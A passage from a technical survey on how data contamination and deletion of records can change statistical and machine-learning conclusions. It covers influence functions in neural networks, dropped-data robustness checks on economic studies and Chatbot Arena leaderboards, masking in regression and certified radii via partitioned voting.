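As contamination approaches this point, the curvature at the right-hand minimum shrinks to zero, so the decision becomes more and more sensitive to further contamination. At 28% contamination, the decision moves nearly nineteen times as fast per unit of contamination as it did at the start, and the rate grows without limit over the last 0.3 percentage points.

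A larger tolerance barely increases the exact radius here. At a tolerance of 0.4, the first-order radius is 81%, but the exact radius for gradient descent from h* is 28.2%. Every tolerance from 0.43 to 2.15 has an exact radius of 28.3%, because the decision skips the values in between.

### Redescending estimators

Long before deep learning, robust statisticians found that the stationarity equation of a redescending estimator can have several solutions. This can happen because these estimators use losses whose gradient falls back towards zero for distant records, as the β-divergence loss of Ghosh and Jana does.

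Suppose an estimator of a centre ignores every record more than 4 units from the current estimate. Three-quarters of the records lie within half a unit of 0 and average 0, and the rest are bad records equal to 20. A search that starts at the median settles at 0, and the bad records have no effect. The mean is 5, which is at least 4.5 units from every record, so the gradient there is exactly zero and a search that starts there stops immediately. A search that starts near 20 converges to 20.

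The influence function at the solution near 0 doesn't show this, because a record at 20 has zero influence there. The usual remedy is to start the optimization from another robust estimate, such as the median, but neural networks have no obvious equivalent.

In linear regression, a convex loss would avoid having several solutions. However, Ghosh and Jana point out that convex losses, including absolute error, have a breakdown point of zero in regression when the predictors can be extreme. The choice between convex and non-convex losses is less clear in a network, because even a loss that is convex in the predictions usually gives an objective with several minima in the weights.

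### Testing influence functions on networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017 and showed that, on a small image network, these functions could predict the effect of removing a training record. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far this result extended in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed one training record at a time, continued training from the fitted parameters, and compared the actual change in the loss on a test record with the predicted change.

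Their smallest test used Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and a network small enough that they could compute the curvature matrix exactly. They compared predicted and actual changes using Spearman correlation, which considers only rankings. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the curvature matrix had no inverse, so they added 0.001 to the curvature in every direction, and the correlation was 0.508. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

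The next table shows their Spearman correlations for larger networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each correlation covers the 40 training records with the largest estimated influence on the test record with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
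| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay usually helped, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks did better without it. Using a more typical test record lowered LeNet's correlation on MNIST from 0.51 to 0.29.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on another. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

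Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times from different random starts. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they too saw the correlation fall sharply for larger networks, so the two papers disagree mainly about very small networks.

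Epifano and colleagues also criticise the test. On MNIST, the loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They object to Spearman correlation too, which is about 0.85 in two of their examples, even though the predicted changes match the actual ones apart from scale in one and differ substantially in the other.

This objection matters a great deal for a robustness radius, because even a correlation of 0.97 would not show that r/γ* is accurate. If every estimated influence is ten times too small, the ranking is still perfect, but the first-order radius is ten times too large. The radius also depends on the worst record that anyone could add, whereas these experiments remove records already in the data.

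### What the estimates approximate

Bae and colleagues asked what influence estimates for networks do predict, if they don't predict retraining. They split the difference between an estimate and the result of retraining without a record into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random start and continuing from the fitted parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from adding a constant to the curvature, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the fitted parameters.
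- The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before reaching a minimum, so further training moves the parameters even if nobody removes a record.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

In their experiments, the three gaps accounted for most of the difference, while the linearisation and solver errors were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates answer a different question from the one people usually ask. They call the quantity that the estimates do approximate the proximal Bregman response function. For removing a record z with weight ε, it is the h that minimises

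average of D(h, h_s) − εℓ(h, z) + (λ/2)‖h − h_s‖²

Here h_s is the trained network, and D measures how far the predictions of h are from those of h_s on each training record. With squared error or cross-entropy, the D term is equivalent to training on the predictions of h_s instead of the original labels. The last term penalises any change in the parameters. The solution is therefore a network with a different loss on z, but with parameters and other predictions close to those of h_s.

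They compared the estimated changes in test loss with the results of three kinds of retraining on MNIST. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from fitted parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
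| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 records, one at a time. With so few, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, so most of the figures in the first two columns are consistent with no relationship. The figures in the last column are far above that level for every network.

The proximal response may be enough for finding mislabelled records, but a robustness radius must also account for the possibility that a network trained from scratch on contaminated data could end up far from h_s. The proximal objective excludes this possibility by keeping the network close to h_s. Contamination also involves many records at once, and Bae and colleagues found that as they removed more of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

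### Damping

The constant λ that produces the proximity gap is called damping. Adding λ to the curvature in every direction changes the curvature matrix H to H + λI. Large-scale methods usually also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that leaves out how the network curves as its parameters change. If the loss is convex in the network's outputs, this matrix has no negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies this damped Gauss-Newton matrix to language models.

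*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing networks' internal workings, explains that this fix works because the proximal Bregman objective has a minimum at h_s by construction and an invertible curvature matrix there, so the implicit function theorem applies. The damped formula is then the exact influence function of the proximal problem, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes.

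The damped influence function is not that of the original problem. In the two-coefficient regression, the bad record's gradient has size √2 along the flat line, where the curvature is zero. With damping, the record's influence becomes √2/λ, so the first-order radius against it is rλ/√2. The table gives this radius for a tolerance of r = 0.1, along with the exact radius when training actually includes the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²).

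| Damping λ | Damped first-order radius | Exact radius, penalty in training | Exact radius, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0071% | 0.0082% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071% | 0.082% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71% | 0.82% | 0 |

An analyst can therefore obtain almost any radius by choosing the damping strength λ. If training includes the same penalty, the damped radius is a reasonable and slightly cautious estimate. If training doesn't include it, the estimate is positive even though the true radius is zero.

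Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss itself. If the loss is convex, the penalty makes the total strongly convex, so the guarantee derived earlier holds. In a network, the loss can curve downwards by more than the penalty curves upwards. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a direction with a curvature of about −5 in an image network whose regularisation was about 0.0001. Making the curvature positive in every direction would take a regularisation strength λ above 5, about 50,000 times the value used in training.

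The Gauss-Newton matrix omits negative curvature, so it can produce an estimate even where no minimum exists. For example, the loss (h² − 1)²/4, where h² is the network's prediction, has a local maximum at h = 0. The true curvature there is −1, but the Gauss-Newton curvature, 2h², is zero. With damping λ = 1, a bad record with a gradient of size 1 has a damped influence of 1, so the first-order radius at a tolerance of 0.1 is 10%. In fact, the slightest push away from h = 0 sends gradient descent to 1 or −1.

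Damping also has an interpretation in terms of training time. In the two-coefficient regression, suppose gradient descent with tiny steps starts at (0, 0) on contaminated data. After time T, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, a − b has moved from 0 to

1 − e^(−2εT)

which is about 2εT for small ε. The damped influence function gives 2ε/λ, so damping of λ corresponds to training for a time of 1/λ. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that is 100,000 steps. Damped influence is therefore better suited to a limited period of fine-tuning than to training until nothing changes.

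### Influence over the course of training

As shown earlier, an invertible curvature matrix guarantees a solution near h* when contamination is small enough. But Schioppa and colleagues point out that retraining may not reach that solution.

They also bound how far two training runs can drift apart when they start at the same point and use the same random numbers, but one has a slightly different loss. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Let A limit how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move, and let Cε limit how much the contamination changes the gradient. At the end of training, the two runs are at most

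CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

apart. This needs no minimum and no inverse curvature, so setting it equal to r gives a lower bound on the radius for that particular run. Unfortunately the exponential soon makes the bound useless. With C = 1, A = 30 and a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is at least 0.25% when S is 0.1. When S is 0.5, the bound falls to about one part in fifty trillion.

Actual training runs also drifted apart exponentially. Schioppa and colleagues gave 16 training records extra weight while training the language model BERT and a ResNet image classifier. For both models, the distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. In a separate test, they reduced the weight of single records. Influence scores predicted the changes in BERT's test losses well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. The correlation for the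 ResNet was never as high, and it also declined.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take a more favourable view of influence functions. They follow the sensitivity of the parameters through training step by step, a method called unrolled differentiation. For one parameter with curvature H, learning rate η and a bad record with gradient g, the sensitivity s changes at each step near a minimum according to

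s_next = (1 − ηH)s − ηg

If H is positive and η is small, s converges to −g/H, which is the influence function. If H is zero, the size of s grows by η|g| at every step, and if H is negative, it grows exponentially.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove the corresponding result for networks with many parameters. Under their assumptions, which include a gradually decreasing learning rate and fast enough convergence to a minimum, the sensitivity approaches the influence function plus a part that lies entirely in flat directions. In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat part hardly affected the measured outputs.

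The theorem also assumes that the record's gradient has no component in the flat directions. This assumption may be reasonable for removing an ordinary training record, but an adversary can choose a record that violates it. In the two-coefficient regression, the bad record's gradient lies entirely along the flat line. The sensitivity of a − b after time T is 2T, which grows as long as training continues.

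Their main proposal is to treat a trained network as a random draw, because the starting point and the order of the data vary between runs, and to ask how contamination changes the distribution of outcomes. In the example with two minima, suppose training starts at a random point between −1 and 1. On clean data, 50.5% of runs end on the right, compared with 47.9% when 5% of records have the loss h. If we tolerate a change of five percentage points in this share, the radius is about 9%.

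This gives a meaningful radius even when no single run is stable. It suits someone who trains many networks and averages them, but a team that deploys one network may get one whose decision flipped. The average may also not reveal a change in the spread across runs. In a small regression experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training record whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

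### Influence without inverting the curvature

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse curvature by using a probability distribution over parameter values. Values with a lower training loss are more likely, and an extra penalty keeps the distribution near the trained parameters. The influence of a record on some quantity, such as the loss on a test record, is minus the covariance between the record's loss and that quantity under this distribution.

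The covariance stays finite at a flat minimum. Without the extra penalty, the clean loss h⁴/4 and n records give h a probability density proportional to e^(−nh⁴/4). Contamination by records with loss −h moves the average h at an initial rate of n times the variance of h, or about 0.68√n. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first-order radius is 0.15% with 10,000 records, where the rate is 68, and 0.015% with a million records, where the rate is 676.

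The minimum itself has a radius of 0.1% in both cases, so the Bayesian figure is too high in one and too low in the other. That figure describes the average over the posterior, whose width depends on n, and it is still based only on the initial rate of change.

Kreer and colleagues show that their measure agrees to leading order with the ordinary influence function when the curvature matrix is invertible, and with the damped version when they add the penalty. They report that it predicts retraining results about as well as the best classical approximations, and they apply it to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The definition of the cloud includes the strength of the penalty, which they acknowledge nobody has a rigorous way to choose. A cloud that stays near the trained parameters also misses any better minimum elsewhere.

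In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) check influence scores for language models by controlling what the models learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same text without the sentences containing the pattern, to confirm that the first model had learned it from those sentences. They also tested factual knowledge, and then checked whether three influence methods ranked the relevant sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

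These scores can help find relevant training text, but they can't give a value for γ*. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking. This discards the size of the largest influence, which is needed to compute a robustness radius.

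## How little real data can change a conclusion?

For a large network, it is hard to check an influence estimate against the actual effect of contamination. A related question for a finite data set is how few of the existing records we would have to delete to change the conclusion. This is easier to check, because we can delete a proposed set of records, refit and see whether the conclusion changes. Economists have applied this test to well-known field experiments, and machine learning researchers have applied it to the leaderboards that rank language models.

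### The smallest dropped share

Suppose that n records support a conclusion, such as "the programme raised incomes". Write S for a set of records and |S| for their number. The smallest dropped share is

q* = min { |S|/n : refitting without S changes the conclusion }

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) defines this quantity and covers three ways a conclusion can change. The estimate can switch sign, gain or lose statistical significance, or become significant in the opposite direction.

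Deleting records is the reverse of contaminating data. If we delete a share q of the records, the full data set is a mixture of the kept records, with weight 1 − q, and the deleted ones, with weight q. We can treat the kept records as the clean data and the deleted ones as contamination. If the deletion changes the conclusion, then contamination at level q was enough to produce the original conclusion, so the robustness radius around the kept records is at most q.

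It doesn't give the same bound for the radius around the full data set, because contamination as defined earlier can't single out records for removal. It does give an upper bound on that radius under trimming or total variation, since both allow selective deletion.

### Searching for the records

We can't find q* by trying every set. A data set of 400 records has about 1.05 billion sets of four, and if each refit takes a second, checking them all takes more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use the influence function instead. To first order, deleting a record z changes the estimate by −IF(z)/n, where the influence function is computed on the data set itself. Their algorithm has four steps:

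1. Fit the model once and compute every record's influence on the quantity of interest.
2. Sort the records by how far deleting each one would push that quantity towards a different conclusion.
3. Go down the list, adding up the predicted changes until they reach the change required.
4. Delete those records, refit the model and check whether the conclusion changes.

For a conclusion about statistical significance, the quantity of interest is the end of the confidence interval nearer to zero, so a record's influence includes its effect on the standard error.

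For example, suppose an estimate from 1,000 records is 0.05, and deleting any one of the most influential records lowers it by 0.003. If these effects add up, 16 deletions lower the estimate by 0.048, to just above zero, and 17 lower it by 0.051, which changes its sign. The predicted share is therefore 1.7% of the records. If the estimate is a mean, each of these influential records has a value of about 3.05. The exact mean is 0.0013 without 16 of them and −0.0018 without 17, so the refit confirms the prediction.

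An adversary can insert the most damaging point repeatedly but can delete each existing record only once. Suppose that deleting the most influential record lowers the estimate by 0.01 and deleting any other lowers it by at most 0.001. Changing the estimate's sign then takes at least 42 deletions, or 4.2% of the records. If the adversary can insert copies of a point with an equally large influence in the opposite direction, contamination of about 0.5% is enough. The difference can be far greater when the database accepts values more extreme than any it already contains.

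If the refit changes the conclusion, q* is at most the share of the data deleted, however crude the search was. If it doesn't, a different set of the same size or smaller still might, so a failed search gives no lower bound on q*. Step 3 without the refit gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Economic studies

Broderick and colleagues applied the algorithm to several well-known studies. One surveyed participants in Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, about a year after the winners gained access. Another measured how Progresa, which gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen Mexican villages, affected both those households and their neighbours who were not poor. Seven others, in seven countries, tested whether access to small loans raised household business profits.

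The table shows how many observations the algorithm deleted to change each result. The Medicaid estimates are for people who enrolled because they won the lottery.

| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Sign changes | Significance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: health at least good | 0.133 (0.026) | 275 (1.18%) | 162 (0.69%) |
| Medicaid: days of good mental health | 2.08 (0.64) | 123 (0.57%) | 42 (0.19%) |
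| Progresa: consumption, poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |
| Progresa: consumption, other households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |
| Microcredit in Mexico: profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) |
| Microcredit in Mongolia: profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 2 (0.21%) |

Refitting confirmed every change in the table. In some other cases, where the goal was a significant result of the opposite sign, refitting reversed the sign but the estimate fell just short of significance.

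In the Mexican microcredit study of about 16,500 households, deleting one household changed the sign of the estimated effect. The algorithm predicted that the deletion would raise the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, and the refit gave 0.40. The standard error fell from 5.88 to 3.19, so this household accounted for about 70% of the estimate's sampling variance. Deleting 15 households produced a significant positive effect of 7.03.

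This result doesn't overturn the study, which had found no significant effect. An estimate of −4.5 with a standard error of 5.9 is compatible with a small gain or a small loss, so a careful reader would not have relied on its sign. The Medicaid results are more surprising, because most of them were highly significant.

Removing outliers in advance doesn't necessarily help. The Progresa researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption, all of them non-poor. The results for non-poor households were still much more fragile than those for poor households, which the exclusion did not affect.

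Broderick and colleagues also combined all seven microcredit studies in a more elaborate Bayesian model, designed for profits with heavy tails. Deleting 74 households (0.21%) still changed the sign of the estimated average effect on positive profits.

### Signal and noise

A result can be highly significant and still depend on a small share of the data. To see why, let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the standard deviation of the influence function over the records. Broderick and colleagues call Δ the signal and σ the noise. Deleting the most influential share q changes the estimate by about

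σ · T_q

where T_q depends on how the influences are distributed but not on their scale. The approximation predicts a reversal when Δ/σ is at most T_q.

For normally distributed influences, T_q is 0.0266 at q = 1%. It cannot exceed √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.0995 at 1%, and it reaches this limit when the deleted records all have one influence value and the kept records all have another. Broderick and colleagues found a value of 0.0022 for a sample from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so outliers make an analysis fragile by raising σ, not T_q.

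The standard error, σ/√n, shrinks as the data set grows, but σT_q doesn't. With normally distributed influences, an estimate must be at least about 0.0266√n standard errors from zero to keep its sign when we delete the worst 1% of records. That is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 records and 27 with a million. An estimate from a million records can therefore be 20 standard errors from zero and still change sign when we delete less than 1% of them.

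The hospital from the earlier examples has 10,000 records with an average benefit of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 3, which puts the average 6.7 standard errors above zero. If the benefits are roughly normal, deleting the most favourable 2.8% of records makes the average negative. Contaminating just under 2% of the records with benefits of −10 is also enough, because −10 is more extreme than nearly all of the real benefits.

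We can also apply the formula to the Medicaid study. The estimate for good health is 5.1 standard errors above zero, so with about 23,300 respondents Δ/σ is about 0.034. If the influences were normally distributed, we would have to drop 1.3% of respondents, close to the 1.18% in the table. For a second outcome, health that is "not poor", the estimate is 5.5 standard errors above zero and the same calculation gives about 1.4%, but the algorithm had to drop only 0.66%. This is probably because relatively few people report poor health, so their answers have large and similar influences, which raises T_q.

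Deleting a small share of the data can change a conclusion even when the model is correct and the records are accurate. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with normal errors that met every model assumption, and some estimates still changed sign after they deleted less than 1% of the data. A finding of "no significant effect" is especially fragile in large samples. The change needed to make it significant is proportional to σ/√n, so in a large enough sample, deleting any fixed share of the data will produce it.

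How much a reader should worry depends on how the data could have gone missing. The worst case is losing the 1% of people whose answers most favour the conclusion, while losing a random 1% would hardly matter. The Medicaid data cover only people who answered a survey, so some selective loss is plausible, but it would have to be extremely selective to match the worst case. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying fragile results to populations that differ slightly from the one studied, but they don't recommend discarding those results.

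### Language-model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each language model i has a score θ_i, and the probability that a user prefers it to model j is

1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, so fitting them is empirical risk minimisation with the logistic loss. Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss as two games and each tie as one win and one loss.

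A vote's influence on a score is roughly the difference between the result and its predicted probability, divided by the curvature, so upsets matter most. Suppose a language model has played 1,000 games with a predicted 75% chance of winning each, and has lost two more that it had a predicted 95% chance of winning. If the other scores are fixed, the curvature is about 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 187.5, because the two upsets add less than 0.1. Deleting one upset raises the model's score by about 0.95/187.5, or 0.005, so deleting both closes a gap of 0.01 with the leader. With a gap that small, users prefer the leader in 50.25% of direct comparisons.

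Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested public data from Chatbot Arena and several related platforms. They checked whether deleting votes could change which language models are in the top k by comparing each model in the top k with each one outside it, starting with the closest pairs. For each pair, they computed every vote's influence on the difference between the two scores, deleted the most influential votes and refit. On a data set of about 50,000 votes, the check took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

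Deleting two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the leader on an early Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which version led at first, but the January version lost both of the deleted votes, so deleting them must have moved it into first place.

In both cases, the user had preferred an answer from a much lower-ranked language model to GPT-4's. Huang, Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's higher both times. But a search for the most influential votes will tend to find wins by lower-ranked models, so this doesn't show that the votes were careless.

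The next table shows how many deleted votes changed the leader on each platform. Some data sets used a language model as the judge instead of people.

| Platform | Judge | Votes deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
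| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The shares are upper bounds on q*, since a better search might find smaller sets. The paper's formula for a vote's influence wrongly multiplies it by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a win. This makes upsets look less influential than they are. If the software contains the same error, the search may have missed smaller sets. The reported flips are still valid, because Huang, Shen and colleagues refitted the model each time.

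The share for Chatbot Arena is small mostly because the two leaders were so close. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed every game played by the runner-up, changing the leader required deleting another 38 votes. When they also removed the games of the next three models, it required deleting 63, or about 0.1%. The effect also appears outside language models. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley-Terry ranking of the NBA's history.

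Deleting votes at random has much less effect. In 100 trials that each deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader on Chatbot Arena stayed the same 77 times, and the leaders on the other platforms never changed. Chatbot Arena's leader lost its place in the other 23 trials because its lead was very small.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, which places one language model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Bringing another model into this leading group required deleting 29 votes, nearly fifteen times as many as for the simple ranking but still only 0.05% of the total.

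MT-bench, from 2023, was the most robust of the language-model benchmarks. Moving first place from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 took 92 of the 3,355 human votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, whereas the other platforms use prompts and votes that their users submit.

Comparing MT-bench with Chatbot Arena doesn't isolate the effect of expert annotators or of question quality. Expert annotators can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench is also far more robust when a language model judges both. MT-bench also compares only six language models, and a wider gap between the top two would make any ranking more robust, whatever the quality of the questions. A fairer test would collect expert and crowd votes on the same pair of closely matched models.

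Deleting votes also doesn't test how well a leaderboard resists attack, since an attacker can cast new ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million real ones changed the top rankings.

### How accurate are the predictions for groups?

Adding up the influences of many records ignores how deleting one changes the effect of deleting the next. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compares the predicted and actual effects of deleting many kinds of groups of records from several real data sets. The predictions correlated well with the actual effects, even when the errors were large. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises only in certain settings.

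Predicted changes can be too small and still correlate strongly with the actual changes, as the mean shows. Deleting a share q of the records changes the mean by exactly 1/(1 − q) times the predicted amount, because the sum is divided by fewer records. If each group we compare contains 20% of the data, every prediction is a fifth too small, yet the correlation is perfect. As with the radius, a high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee the right value of q*, although we will see a large error when we refit.

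Broderick and colleagues prove that their approximation becomes accurate as the share of data dropped goes to zero. They don't expect the theorem's constants to be useful in practice, and the theorem may apply only to shares below 1/n, which is less than one of the n records.

The approximation failed completely in their Bayesian analysis of microcredit. One parameter describes how much the effect varies between countries, and the logarithm of its estimate was −2.31. They looked for the 0.5% of households whose deletion would reduce it most. The approximation predicted a fall to −4.07, but refitting without those households raised it to −0.15, a substantial increase in the estimated variation. The original estimate was already close to zero, the smallest value the parameter can take, where it responded to deletions in a highly nonlinear way.

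### Masking and other failures

The linear approximation sometimes misses a small set of records that could change the conclusion. Broderick and colleagues argue that it would find any such set, but *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can miss one even for a straight line fitted by least squares.

One example has 1,000 records that follow a line with slope −1, plus a single record at x = y = 1,000,000. That outlier pulls the fitted line almost exactly through itself, so the slope is close to 1. Deleting it would return the slope to about −1. But the algorithm chooses which record to delete by its influence, which in least squares is proportional to the record's residual, its vertical distance from the fitted line. The outlier's residual is almost zero, so the algorithm deletes an ordinary record instead, and the slope stays positive.

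We could avoid this error by calculating the exact effect of deleting each record separately, which takes little compute for least squares. But one outlier can still mask the effect of deleting another. Suppose we fit y = hx to ordinary records with Σx² = 100 and Σxy = −100, which gives a slope of −1, and then add two records at x = y = 100.

| Records deleted | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.990 |
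| One outlier | 0.980 |
| Both outliers | −1 |

Deleting either outlier alone changes the slope by only 0.01 because the other keeps the line nearly in place, an effect statisticians call masking. Adding the two changes together gives a predicted slope of 0.97 after both deletions, but the actual slope is −1.

Refitting without both outliers would reveal the sign change here, but masking can also put the wrong records at the top of the list. In a second example from Huang, Burt and colleagues, 1,000 records lie around x = 0 and follow a line with slope −1, while ten others lie around x = 25, well above that line. The fitted slope is 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten. If we choose records to delete by adding up their individual effects, exact or approximate, we get a mixture of ordinary records and outliers, and deleting this mixture doesn't change the sign.

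In a third example, x barely varies among the 1,000 ordinary records, so the slope depends mostly on ten records some distance away. Deleting those ten changes the slope from 7.40 to −1.04, and the additive methods again choose the wrong set.

The usual remedy is a greedy search, which deletes the record with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects and repeats. Once it deletes one of the outliers, the others become easier to detect. The table shows which methods found a set of records whose deletion changes the sign. It includes two methods built for least squares, by Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) and by Freund and Hopkins (2023).

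| Method | One outlier | Ten outliers | Little variation in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influences | No | No | No |
| Sum of exact single effects | Yes | No | No |
| Greedy search with influences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy search with exact effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moitra and Rohatgi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freund and Hopkins | No | No | No |
| Freund and Hopkins, with a good starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes |

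Huang, Burt and colleagues report that the greedy search with exact effects was the only method that never failed in any of their tests, which also included real data. It could also be orders of magnitude faster than the specialised methods. Greedy search isn't guaranteed to work either, since Moitra and Rohatgi had already constructed a data set on which it fails, but Huang, Burt and colleagues found no realistic example where it did. For most analysts, greedy search with exact effects is the best search to try first.

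The Chatbot Arena study used the sum of influences without a greedy search, so it could miss influential sets, as Huang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't affect the two-vote result, but for MT-bench, a set smaller than the reported 2.74% of votes might also change the leader.

### Exact answers for linear regression

When we fit y = hx by least squares, sorting the records gives the exact minimum number of deletions that changes the slope's sign. The slope is Σxy/Σx², so its sign depends only on Σxy. If the slope is positive, we delete records in decreasing order of xy until the sign changes. The two outliers in the masking example have xy = 10,000 each, so we delete them first.

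With an intercept a, the problem becomes harder. Give each record a weight w, which is 1 if we keep it and 0 if we delete it. The slope is zero after the deletions if some value of a satisfies both

Σw(y − a) = 0

Σwx(y − a) = 0

The weights multiply the unknown intercept a, so we can't solve for them together with linear methods. But for any fixed a, both equations are linear in the weights. If we also allow weights between 0 and 1, finding the smallest total deletion is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even with many records.

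Moitra and Rohatgi's method, as Huang, Burt and colleagues describe it, solves such a programme for each point on a grid of possible values for the other coefficients. The number of programmes grows roughly as P^(P/2) for P coefficients. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 programmes for ten coefficients and about ten trillion for twenty, so the method is practical only for small regressions.

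Freund and Hopkins use a commercial solver that repeatedly divides the range of possible solutions into smaller regions, which in principle finds the exact optimum. But in the tests above, the solver failed to find any of the three influential sets unless it started from the rounded solution to the version with fractional weights. An exact formulation yields a proof only if the solver finishes and its numerical errors are small enough.

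Fractional weights can also give a lower bound on how many records must be deleted to change the sign. Suppose the smallest total deletion needed, over all possible intercepts, is 8.3 records. Deleting whole records is a special case of fractional deletion, so no set of eight can change the sign. Checking only a grid of intercepts doesn't establish this, because an intercept between two grid points might need less deletion, and a valid bound has to cover those intercepts too.

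Moitra and Rohatgi, Freund and Hopkins, and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) developed algorithms that prove lower bounds on q* for linear regression. These algorithms don't readily identify the influential records, so an analyst would use them alongside a greedy search. For example, if the search finds 17 of 1,000 records whose deletion changes the sign, and an algorithm proves that deleting any 14 records would not change it, then q* lies between 1.5% and 1.7%.

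## Can a radius be proved without the small-contamination approximation?

The strongly convex bound and the auditing algorithms for linear regression don't rely on the small-contamination approximation, but neither covers neural networks. Other proofs cover classifiers, including neural networks, but most require changing how the model is trained. These proofs give a certified radius, which is a proved lower bound on the robustness radius.

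The decision here is usually the class a model assigns to a single input, and that class must not change, so each input has its own radius. Unlike the first-order radius, a certified radius never exceeds the true radius, but it is often far below it.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. The method has four steps:

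1. Calculate a number for each training record from its contents alone. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k, the number of models, and use the remainder to assign the record to one of k groups.
3. Train one model on each group, with the records in sorted order and a fixed random seed.
4. For a new input, return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

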